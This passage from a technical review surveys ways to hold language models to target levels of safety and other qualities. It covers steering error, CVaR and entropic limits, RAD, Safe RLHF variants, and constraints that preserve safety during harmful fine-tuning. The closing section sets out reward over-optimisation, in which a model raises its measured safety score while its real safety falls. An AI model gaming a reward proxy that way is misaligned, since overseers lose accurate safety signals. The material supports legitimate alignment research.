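For example, suppose a text scores 0.4 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, because the model made two thirds of the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.71, because formality rose as much as difficulty. A test of difficulty alone would have missed the change in formality.

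The main test covered 2,048 requests to change three of four qualities: difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. The prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much", and the scoring allowed for their vagueness. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random results. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects hardly decreased. Even for Llama-3.3-70B, median orthogonality was 0.72, which corresponds to a change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. When a request involves several changes, orthogonality also includes errors in their proportions.

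Some side effects follow associations in ordinary writing. When asked only for harder text, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.40 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when it moved them in opposite directions. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. Choosing the best of four answers from an 8-billion-parameter model gave a lower error than a single answer from any model tested. Each further doubling of the number of answers reduced the median error by at most 0.03.

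Chang and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on difficulty and formality with reinforcement learning, penalizing the squared steering error. Each training request changed only one quality.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 answers, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
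| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error made the requested changes much more accurate but didn't reduce side effects on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the original model returned 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Training only on the size of the requested change more than doubled the side effects, so a training objective for target levels needs to include the qualities that should stay the same.

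The trained model also had nearly equal side effects whether a request changed both qualities in the same direction or in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the qualities separately. But the gap closed mostly because side effects got worse for the easier requests, those that changed both qualities in the same direction. Their orthogonality score, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite changes fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

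### Correcting the answer after measuring it

If software can measure the quality, the system can check each answer and correct it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tests this on English reading passages at five levels of difficulty. Each level is a range of US school grades, and a passage's grade is estimated by averaging four readability formulas. Level 3, for example, covers grades 10 to 12.

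Three commercial models were each prompted to write 38 passages without feedback on difficulty, and only 21 to 32 per cent of each model's passages fell within the requested range. Passages were about 2 to 3 grades too easy for Levels 1 and 2, about 6 grades too hard for Level 3, and about 9 to 12 grades too hard for Levels 4 and 5.

Changing the request would not fully correct these errors, even though they are consistent, because no request produced passages that averaged between grades 8 and 14, where Levels 2 to 4 lie. Adding the errors to the middle of each range puts the average passage at grade 6 or 7 for a Level 2 request and at about grade 17 for a Level 3 request.

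Zhou and colleagues instead used a feedback loop. Their software measures a passage and, if it is outside the requested range, prompts the model to replace words or restructure sentences. It keeps an edit only if the passage gets closer to the target and still contains enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. After at most five rounds, and fewer than two on average, 92.5 to 98.8 per cent of passages were in range, depending on the model.

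The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of feedback, because the loop started from existing passages while the other test generated them from scratch. Still, the success rates of the two models used in both tests rose from 32 to 92.5 per cent and from 21 to 98.8 per cent. The loop optimises the same formula that determines success, so the result doesn't show that readers would find the passages easier or harder. The check on content also misses some errors. Zhou and colleagues note that changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass.

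Like the multiplier updates in Safe RLHF and CAID, the loop measures a shortfall and responds to it, but it corrects one answer at a time and leaves the model unchanged. This suits a target that applies to each answer individually, but it uses many tokens, roughly 9,000 to 20,000 per accepted passage.

### One input or a new multiplier

A conditioned model is clearly more practical when users want different levels, because it needs only one training run and one copy of the network, and it generates only one answer per question.

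The multiplier calculation predicts the average reward before training, but the number in a conditioned prompt has no guaranteed relation to the average reward. Developers can partly correct for this by running the conditioned model on a set of prompts at several inputs, recording the average rewards, and using the input whose result is closest to the target. If the average reward rises steadily with the input, they can search for the right input by bisection, as they do for λ. The high rank correlations of MOC suggest that a steady rise is realistic for two rewards. The search can fail if the achieved level jumps, as it does between reading levels, because there may be no input that produces the target.

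A conditioned model also gives no warning when a request is infeasible. If a user in the toy case asked for helpfulness of 2 and safety of 1, the multipliers would grow without limit and reveal the conflict, but a conditioned model would still return an answer. If that answer missed the request, the user couldn't tell whether the combination was impossible or only absent from the training data. A feasible combination may be absent even if each of its levels appears in other combinations, and the result then depends on how well the network extrapolates.

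The two methods can work together. Before requesting a combination of levels in a prompt, a user can check whether it is achievable by scoring samples from the reference model, and can use λ to calculate the levels to request. In the toy case, the calculation for a safety floor of 0.8 gives a helpfulness of 1.04, which the user of a conditioned model would otherwise have to guess.

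## What if the average meets the target but the worst answers do not?

In the toy case, unsafe answers score 0 and safe ones score 1, so a model with an average safety of 0.8 can still give the unsafe answer one time in five. The user can instead set a minimum for the worst answers, for example by requiring the worst fifth to average at least 0.5. At most half of that fifth can then be unsafe, or one answer in ten overall. This requirement raises the multiplier from 2.68 to 3.49 and lowers helpfulness from 1.04 to 0.92.

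In this case the user could have got the same policy by asking for an average safety of 0.9, because safety has only two values. When some failures are much worse than others, setting a minimum for the worst answers is different from setting a target for the average.

### Four ways to describe bad outcomes

The table compares three models that all average 0.8 on safety.

| | Every answer scores 0.8 | A fifth score 0, the rest 1 | A twentieth score −3, the rest 1 |
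|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of answers below 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.80 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| Entropic value (*k* = 1) | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

A *chance constraint* limits how often answers fail. The user chooses a threshold τ and a tolerated failure rate α, and requires

$$P\big(r(x,y)\ge\tau\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha.$$

It doesn't measure how badly an answer fails, so with a threshold of 0.5 it ranks the model with rare severe failures above the one with frequent mild ones.

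*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of answers. It reverses that preference when α is 5 per cent. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a formula for it that avoids sorting the answers:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-r)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. The best η is the score that a share α of the answers fall below, and at that η the formula gives the average of those answers. When the toy model gives A one time in ten and α is 0.2, the best η is 1 and the CVaR is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

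The *entropic value* takes every answer into account but gives low scores exponentially more influence:

$$V_k(r)=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kr}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{k}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The approximation on the right is accurate when *k* times the spread of the scores is small. For the model with frequent mild failures, it gives 0.72, close to the exact 0.70. For the model with rare severe failures, it gives 0.42, far above the exact −0.30, so a variance penalty can badly understate the danger of such failures.

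Finally, one model has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, for every threshold, the share of its answers that reach the threshold is at least as large as the other model's. A dominant model is at least as good by all the other measures, whatever α, τ or *k* the user prefers. Often neither of two models dominates the other, as with every pair in the table.

### Does the multiplier calculation still work?

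The multiplier calculation works only if the constraint limits an average over the policy's answers. A chance constraint qualifies because it sets a floor on the average of a score that is 1 when the answer reaches τ and 0 otherwise. An entropic floor of *b* also qualifies because it is the same as a ceiling of *e*^(−*kb*) on the average of *e*^(−*kr*). In both cases the developer can replace the original safety score with the new one and keep the tilted policy, the convex dual function and the stored samples.

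CVaR is harder because the best η changes with the policy. For a fixed η, the expression in braces is the average of a transformed score, so the usual calculation works. In the toy case with α at 0.2 and η at 1, the transformed scores are −4 for A and 1 for B and C. A floor of 0.5 then requires a multiplier of 0.70. The developer must then repeat the calculation for other values of η and keep the policy with the best objective.

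The search over η is necessary because the policies that meet a CVaR floor need not form a convex set. Suppose the worst fifth of answers must average at least 0.5. A policy that always scores 0.5 meets this floor, and so does one that scores 0 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise. If a system uses each policy half the time, a twentieth of its answers score 0 and half score 0.5. Its worst fifth then averages only 0.375.

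The user must also decide whether the worst answers are the worst overall or the worst for each prompt. If half of the prompts are harmless, a floor of 0.5 on the worst fifth overall lets the model give the unsafe answer to a fifth of the risky requests. If the floor applies to each prompt, it can do so for only a tenth of them.

All of these requests require more samples than a request about the average. In the toy case, each percentage point of unsafe answers lowers the average by 0.01 and the average of the worst fifth (the CVaR) by 0.05. An estimate of the CVaR is therefore five times as noisy and needs 25 times as many answers for the same precision. If a developer samples 20 answers to a prompt, there is an 82 per cent chance that none is from the worst 1 per cent. Pooling the answers to 2,000 prompts gives about 400 from the worst 1 per cent, but this works only for a floor that applies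 to all prompts together.

### Why the dual function is not a safeguard

The dual function already contains an expression that looks like the entropic value. For a total score *s*, it is

$$\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{s/\beta}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]+\frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s).$$

The dual expression has a positive sign in its exponent, so variation between answers raises its value. In the toy case, helpfulness averages 1.30 under the reference model. The dual expression gives 1.55 at a β of 1, while the entropic value is 0.97 at a *k* of 1.

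The difference comes from who chooses the new probabilities. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, prove that the entropic value is the solution to

$$V_k(r)=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\frac{1}{k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\},$$

where *P* is the original distribution of scores. An imaginary opponent shifts probability towards low scores and pays for each unit of KL divergence. In the dual function, the developer shifts probability towards high scores and pays β per unit. More variation gives either of them more to work with, so it lowers the entropic value and raises the dual function. The exponential in the dual function therefore does nothing to protect the worst answers.

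The multiplier can still give strong protection against severe failures. Suppose that a tenth of the A answers in the toy case, or 5 per cent of all the reference model's answers, contain dangerous instructions and score −3 on safety, but are as helpful as the other A answers. An average floor of 0.8 needs a multiplier of about 2.57, which cuts the dangerous answers to about one in 100,000 because the tilt shrinks exponentially as the safety score drops. A chance constraint that allows a fifth of answers to score below 0.5 does not distinguish between A answers, so it leaves the dangerous ones at 2 per cent.

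That protection disappears when the model meets the average floor without extra weight on safety. The model that scores −3 on a twentieth of its answers and 1 on the rest averages 0.8. If a developer sets the floor at 0.8 and maximising helpfulness doesn't lower the model's safety, the multiplier is zero and the severe failures remain. A trained network may also suppress rare answers less than the ideal policy does. A separate limit on the worst answers is most useful in these cases.

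### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace Safe RLHF's ceiling on the average cost with a comparison of every part of the cost distribution. Their method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let *Q*_π(*q*) be the cost that a share *q* of the policy's answers do not exceed, so that values of *q* near 1 describe the most harmful answers. RAD requires

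$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where the weights *w*(*q*) average to one. Equal weights treat all answers alike, and a developer who cares most about the tail can put more weight on high values of *q*, or put all of it on the worst few per cent, as CVaR does.

During training, RAD samples answers, estimates their cost at a fixed set of quantiles, and compares these estimates with the reference model's costs at the same quantiles. Each answer gets credit for every quantile whose cost it does not exceed. The amount depends on how much a lower cost at that quantile would help meet the requirement. The exact comparison has abrupt changes in slope, so Chittepu and colleagues smooth it with a technique from *optimal transport*, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. A multiplier rises or falls as training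 proceeds, as in Safe RLHF.

The constraint is weaker than dominance because it counts only improvements. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 5, while a new policy has a cost of −10 on 90 per cent of its answers and 50 on the other 10 per cent. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 13.5, so the policy meets a requirement of 10. But the average cost has fallen by only 9, and the cost of the worst tenth of answers has risen from 5 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues show that the drop in weighted average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish. They report that this typically happens near the end of training. Without the (·)₊ in the constraint, improvements and deteriorations would count equally, and the guarantee would not need this condition.

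The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. Before Qwen2.5-3B was aligned, the cost model classified 55 per cent of its answers as safe. The table shows the results for Safe RLHF and for RAD with different weights, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
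| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar |
| RAD, one high quantile only | 88% | Lower |
| RAD, linearly rising weights | 94% | Lower |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | Similar |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | Similar |
| RAD, Wang weights (from insurance) | 96% | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | Lower |

Comparing whole distributions didn't help by itself, since RAD with equal weights was no safer than Safe RLHF. The gains came from giving more weight to the most harmful answers. CVaR weights gave the largest share of safe answers and lowered the cost of the tail. But they reduced the average cost by about 8 per cent less than Safe RLHF did and made answers somewhat less helpful, as one would expect from a method that ignores all but the worst answers. Exponential and Wang weights seem the better compromise, because with them neither the average cost nor helpfulness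 was clearly worse than with Safe RLHF.

Focusing on one quantile gave unstable results, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. A single quantile doesn't describe the answers on either side of it, and its estimate depends on few samples.

GPT-4o-mini also compared the models' answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. RAD with CVaR weights beat Safe RLHF in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and lost in 24.9 per cent. With exponential weights, it won 28.0 per cent and lost 19.9 per cent. The standard deviations for CVaR were 7 to 8 points, so its lead may be due to chance.

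With RAD, a developer can't attach a fixed bonus to each stored answer and solve for a single multiplier in advance, because an answer's credit depends on the quantiles of the current policy. Those quantiles move as training changes the policy.

### Limiting the share of failures

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to preserve a model's safety when it is later trained on a new task. For each prompt paired with a safe answer, they define the damage Δ as the drop in the log-probability the model assigns to that answer. The constraint allows Δ to exceed τ for at most a fraction α of the pairs.

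They motivate the constraint by proving that limiting average damage does not prevent frequent failures. If damage is never negative and averages at most μ, the share of pairs above a threshold τ is limited only loosely, to just under μ/τ. With an average of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, nearly 40 per cent can fail. But damage, Δ, can be negative, because training may make some safe answers more likely. Large improvements on easy prompts can then offset failures on any share of pairs below 100 per cent.

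A hard count of failures gives no gradient, since a small change to the network usually leaves the count the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a smooth or piecewise linear function that is never lower than the count. An exponential function would turn the constraint into a limit on entropic risk. In their experiments, they instead use

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1+10(\Delta_i-\tau)\big)\le\alpha,$$

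with τ at 0.1 and α at 0.05. With these values, the expression inside the maximum is simply 10Δ, so the constraint requires the average of the positive damages to be at most 0.005. By the CVaR formula, this also keeps the average damage of the worst 5 per cent at or below 0.1. The experiments therefore enforced something closer to a CVaR limit than to a limit on the number of failures. It is stricter than the original request. If 1 per cent of pairs had a damage of 1 and the rest had none, only 1 per cent would exceed the threshold, but the average would be 0.01, twice the permitted value.

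At each training step, the method checks whether the normal update would break the constraint. If so, it makes the smallest change to the update that avoids this, at least to a first approximation. With *g* for the left-hand side minus α, and *L* for the loss on the new task, the change subtracts λ∇*g* from the update, where

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\right).$$

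The method recomputes this multiplier at every step, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier gradually. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so if the constraint is already broken, the method tries to restore it in a single step. Sampling noise can still break the constraint because they estimate the gradients from small batches.

In the hardest test, half of the 1,000 new training examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other half taught a task. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A separate classifier judged how harmful the answers to 700 other prompts were.

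| Model | Harmful answers at the start | After ordinary training | With the constraint | Accuracy at the start | After ordinary training | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harmfulness almost unchanged, but the smallest model lost most of the accuracy it could have gained. Fine-tuning was easier on SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. The small Qwen model reached 95.7 per cent accuracy with the constraint and 97.3 per cent without it. When the share of harmful training examples rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the share of harmful answers rose from 31 to 34 per cent with the constraint and from 43 to 55 per cent without it.

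There is less evidence that the method protects the worst answers better than its competitors do. On GSM8K, the 90th percentile of the harm score for Qwen-3.5-9B rose from 0.78 to 0.86. AsFT, which penalises updates that leave the direction of the earlier safety training, kept it to 0.80 but did not improve accuracy. On SST-2, AsFT had a 90th percentile of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the constraint, and slightly higher accuracy. The main comparison also doesn't include a version of the constraint that limits average damage, so we can't tell how much the focus on the worst answers contributed.

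The constraint is also set relative to the starting model, not at an absolute level of safety, and the Llama model gave harmful answers to more than three quarters of the test prompts before the new training. Entesari and Fazlyab note that the constraint measures the probability of fixed safe answers, not the harmfulness of what the model writes. They suggest applying it to a reward model's scores of the model's own answers. They also report that the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

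### Letting the user choose the tail

A developer may not know in advance how cautious each user wants the model to be. RA-RLHF, an earlier method, trains a model to maximise the CVaR at one fixed α, using the lowest-scoring sampled answers to each prompt. Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input. A medical service could set α to 0.1, so that only the worst tenth of answers counts, while a creative-writing service could set it to 0.9, where the CVaR is close to an ordinary average.

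The score *G* in their objective is the reward minus the KL penalty for the individual answer. The training loop draws a prompt and a value of α, samples several answers, and uses a small second network to predict the threshold η for that prompt and α. Each answer then receives

$$u=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta-G)_+.$$

All answers above the threshold receive the same amount, so training does not reward the model for improving them further. With α at 0.1, each point below the threshold reduces that amount by ten points. The algorithm updates the language model and the threshold network together. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, but this may not be the best policy.

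They tried putting α in the prompt, but got better control by changing some of the network's parameters according to α. Their default version stores five sets of adjustments to the attention layers and mixes them in proportions that depend on α. This added about 1 per cent to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, the very small model in the main experiments.

Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the table shows tests at two other values. Harmlessness is the negative of a cost model's score, and sentiment is a classifier's probability that a film review is positive.

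| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model did about as well as models trained separately for each α, and much better than an untrained model with α in its prompt. The sentiment results seem to show the expected trade-off, since the model trained on the worst tenth did better on the worst answers but worse over most answers. But the standard deviations for sentiment are about 0.25, so the difference of 0.10 for the worst 80 per cent could easily be noise.

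The sentiment figures are also inconsistent. For the model trained at an α of 0.9, the paper reports an average of 0.69 for the worst 60 per cent of answers and 0.89 for the worst 80 per cent. The answers between the two cut-offs would then have to average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, but a probability can't exceed 1. The two figures therefore can't describe the same set of answers, and one should be cautious about treating them as evidence of a trade-off.

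The harmlessness task showed no trade-off. The model trained on the worst tenth was more harmless in both columns, and its results were within 0.1 of the single adjustable model's at every level tested. A developer who only cared about harmlessness could have trained one model at an α of 0.1 and used only that. Adjustable caution would be more useful if the cautious setting reduced helpfulness, but this task rewarded only harmlessness.

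Choosing α also determines which answers count, but doesn't set a target level for them. The model then makes their average as high as it can. A user who wants the worst tenth to average at least 0.5 would have to test several values of α, with no guarantee that any would reach it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α is an unsolved problem and recommend that operators of medical or legal services restrict it to a range they have tested.

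### Limiting the risk of drift

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, use CVaR and entropic risk to try to prevent large departures from the reference model, which could damage the model's general abilities. Their method, Ra-DPO, doesn't use a cost model or set a limit on harmful answers.

Ra-DPO applies its risk measure again at every token, so the measure is *nested*. An ordinary CVaR averages over the worst share α of finished answers, whereas a nested CVaR averages over the worst share of possibilities at each step. With two steps and an α of one half, the result may depend only on the worst quarter of complete answers. The measure becomes more cautious as the text gets longer, so α has no simple meaning for the answer as a whole.

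The best policy still has a closed form. At each token, it reweights the reference model by an exponential that uses a risk-adjusted prediction of the final reward instead of the usual average. Zhang and colleagues use this formula to derive a loss for preference pairs. The loss resembles DPO's, with an extra term that compares how far the model has drifted from the reference on the preferred and rejected answers.

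The tests used GPT-2 Large and versions of Pythia with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Ra-DPO generally drifted less from the reference model than earlier versions of DPO and predicted human preferences about as well or better. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the better version of Ra-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for the best alternative. The paper describes this as outperforming a version of GPT-4, which is hard to believe of such small models. The ranking of the methods may still be informative, but the win rates are probably this high because the judge was weak. A user with a safety target would still need a separate constraint.

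### Uneven rewards, disagreement and uncertain estimates

Methods that use similar formulas can protect against quite different things. RVPO, which Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, developed, deals with answers that do well on some rewards and badly on others. GDPO averages the standardised rewards, so an answer with +2 for correctness and −2 for format gets the same total as one with 0 for both. RVPO applies the entropic formula across an answer's rewards:

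$$A=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\Big),$$

where *Z*ⱼ is the standardised score on reward *j*. With *k* at 1, the uneven answer gets −1.33 and the even one 0. As *k* grows, the total approaches the lowest of the scores.

Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, and tested them on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. With the 14-billion-parameter model, RVPO's best checkpoints averaged 0.254 over five runs, against 0.207 for GDPO. Much of this gain didn't depend on the new formula, since using a single overall grade from the same judge gave 0.242 and using only the lowest standardised score gave 0.243. RVPO's advantage was clearer at the end of training, when it still scored 0.217 and GDPO had fallen to 0.042.

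A reward can also be low because its judge is unreliable, and RVPO doesn't distinguish this from a bad answer. When Montero and colleagues flipped half of the judgements on one criterion at random, using the lowest score alone gave that criterion twice its equal share of influence, while RVPO gave it 1.2 times its share. RVPO also sets no absolute minimum score. It standardises scores against other answers to the same prompt, so even if every answer is unsafe, some will score above average on safety. And because RVPO applies its formula to each answer separately, it doesn't limit how often the model fails.

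DARC addresses disagreement between people by choosing among several finished answers, without changing the model. Suppose that every rater gives one answer 5 out of 10, while another answer gets 9 from half the raters and 3 from the other half. The divisive answer has the higher average, 6. With *k* at 1, its entropic value across raters is about 3.7, so DARC returns the answer that everyone rates 5. With *k* at 0.1, the value is about 5.6, so DARC returns the divisive answer. The user can also cap the *risk premium*, which is the average minus the entropic value. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the premium, so the cap doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

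This limits how divisive an answer may be, so an answer that every rater considers mildly harmful has no risk premium. DARC also needs many ratings of each candidate, which are rarely available when a user asks a question. Zou and colleagues therefore estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary when they perturb its input. Their guarantees for human ratings apply to this method only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

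High-confidence RLHF (2025), which Chittepu and colleagues describe as an earlier variant of Safe RLHF, deals with errors in measuring the average. It requires a stated probability that the average cost is below the ceiling, because a model may pass a test by luck. In the toy case, suppose a developer tests 1,000 answers and wants about 95 per cent confidence that at least 80 per cent of the model's answers are safe. The measured share must then be about 82 per cent. The developer gives up a little helpfulness for the extra margin, and the model may still give an unsafe answer nearly one time in five.

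The same kind of guarantee for a rare failure needs a much larger test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 answers, a developer would have to test about 3,000 answers and find no failures.

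## Does a reward level measure what the user asked for?

A language model can meet a safety floor of 0.8 exactly and still be less safe than the user wanted, because the floor applies to a reward model's estimates of safety. These estimates are based on comparisons between answers, which don't determine where zero is on the scale. A user who sets a level therefore needs to know what answers with that score are like, and whether answers with the same score are still like that after the language model has been aligned to reach it.

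### A separate zero for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and adding any function *f*(*x*) of the prompt to every score leaves that difference unchanged:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_0)+f(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0).$$

Two safety models that differ only by such a function fit the comparisons equally well, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero.

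Suppose users send two kinds of risky request in equal numbers, and the possible answers to each are those of the toy case. The safety model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 1 on the first kind, and at 1, 2 and 2 on the second. A floor of 1.3 on the average score then requires 80 per cent of answers to be safe. If users later send only the first kind, the floor cannot be met, since no answer scores above 1. If they send only the second kind, the floor requires 30 per cent of answers to be safe.

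An overall average depends only on the average of *f*, so differences between prompts do no harm as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. They do cause harm when each answer must meet a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, every answer to the second kind of request passes, including the unsafe one. A limit on the worst answers overall has a similar problem, because the lowest scores may come from prompts with a low *f* rather than from the most harmful answers.

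Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for a margin over the reference model. The function *f* appears in both models' averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, a margin of 0.3 requires 80 per cent of answers to be safe whichever kind of request users send, because the reference model answers both kinds safely half the time.

A user who sets a target as a margin over a reference model gives up an absolute standard. A margin of 30 percentage points requires safe answers only 50 per cent of the time if the reference model is safe 20 per cent of the time, and is impossible to meet if the reference model is safe 90 per cent of the time. A company that has to promise at most one unsafe answer in 100 therefore can't choose a suitable margin until it knows how safe the reference model is.

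The size of a margin is also hard to interpret, because the scale measures how consistently annotators choose, not how much harm an answer does. If 95 per cent of annotators prefer a refusal to a rude reply, and 95 per cent prefer it to instructions for a weapon, the gap is 2.9 points in both cases. An average margin also doesn't determine how often the new model does better. A model that gained 5 points on every answer would win 99 per cent of comparisons with the reference model. A model that gained 50 points on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest would have the same average gain but win only about 55 per cent.

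### Answers that nobody compared

A margin removes a shift only if the shift is the same for every answer to a prompt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* describes how the shift can differ between answers. If annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, the comparisons determine the reward gaps within each group but not the gap between the groups. The same can happen when annotators compare answers that used a web search only with each other, or when an AI system labels the easy pairs and people label the hard ones.

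In the toy case, A and B comply at least partly and C refuses. Suppose that nobody has compared C with the others, and the safety model happens to score A and B one point too high and C one point too low. The scores are then 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model averages 1.1. With β at 1, a margin of 0.3 gives a multiplier of about 1.16. The new policy meets the target by the safety model's scores, but it gives the unsafe answer 58 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent before alignment.

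The paper concludes that developers should record how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, as well as which one they prefer. That would not help here if annotators still compared answers only within each group, because the strength of a preference between two refusals doesn't show how refusals compare with partial answers. Some comparisons across the groups would show this, even without any measure of strength.

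### Tying a level to judged behaviour

Judgements of single answers can supply the zero point that the reward scale lacks, as the "unsafe" labels do in Du and colleagues' method. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* relates an existing reward model's harmlessness scores to GPT-4's judgements, using answers sampled from Zephyr-7B to prompts in the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. The scores ran from −36 to 0 and were divided into six equal ranges. The share of answers that GPT-4 considered harmless rose with the score and was about 90 per cent for answers scoring −12 or more.

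This gives −12 a meaning that a user can understand, but the evidence for it is thin. Each range seems to have held 20 answers, in which case the 90 per cent comes from about 40 answers and the true share could plausibly be from 77 to 96 per cent. The result also concerns individual answers, while the paper's decoder, SITAlign, applies the threshold to an expected score. A model could average −12 by scoring −36 on a third of its answers and 0 on the rest.

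The share of harmless answers above the threshold may differ for other prompts, even with the same reward model. Suppose 90 per cent of harmless answers and 10 per cent of harmful ones score above a threshold. If half of all answers are harmless, then 90 per cent of those above the threshold are harmless. If more provocative prompts reduce the harmless share to a fifth, only 69 per cent of those above the threshold are harmless. A different language model can have the same effect by giving harmful answers more often to the same prompts. The decoding experiment that used −12 doesn't test this, because it used Zephyr-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF again.

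A threshold carries over even less well to another reward model. The paper calls choosing one "not particularly challenging in practice", but only "for a given reward model". In its experiment on humour, with a different language model and dataset, the threshold was −0.5. Both thresholds depended on comparisons with the baseline model, so neither was an absolute standard. The ceilings in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also depended on the starting models.

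Converting scores into probabilities is more dependable. The developer has people judge a sample of answers to the prompts that the system will receive, and estimates the share that is harmless at each score. The floor then applies to the average of these estimates, so 0.9 means that 90 per cent of answers are harmless. The multiplier calculation still works because the floor still applies to an average, now of transformed scores. But the developer needs new judgements after alignment, because the estimates describe the old model's answers. About 400 judgements would measure a share near 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points.

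### When a higher score means worse answers

The second round of judging is needed because alignment changes which answers get high scores. Before alignment, most answers with high safety scores may be safe. Raising the average score makes safe answers more common, but it does the same for unsafe answers that the safety model overrates. If the second effect becomes stronger than the first, the score keeps rising while actual safety falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

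A fourth answer, D, shows this in the toy case. D gives dangerous instructions after a long list of warnings. It is as helpful as B and its real safety is 0, but the safety model scores it 2. The reference model produces D 1 per cent of the time and C 19 per cent of the time. The table shows the tilted policy at β = 1.

| λ | Measured safety | Real safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
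| 2 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 2.46 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.39 |

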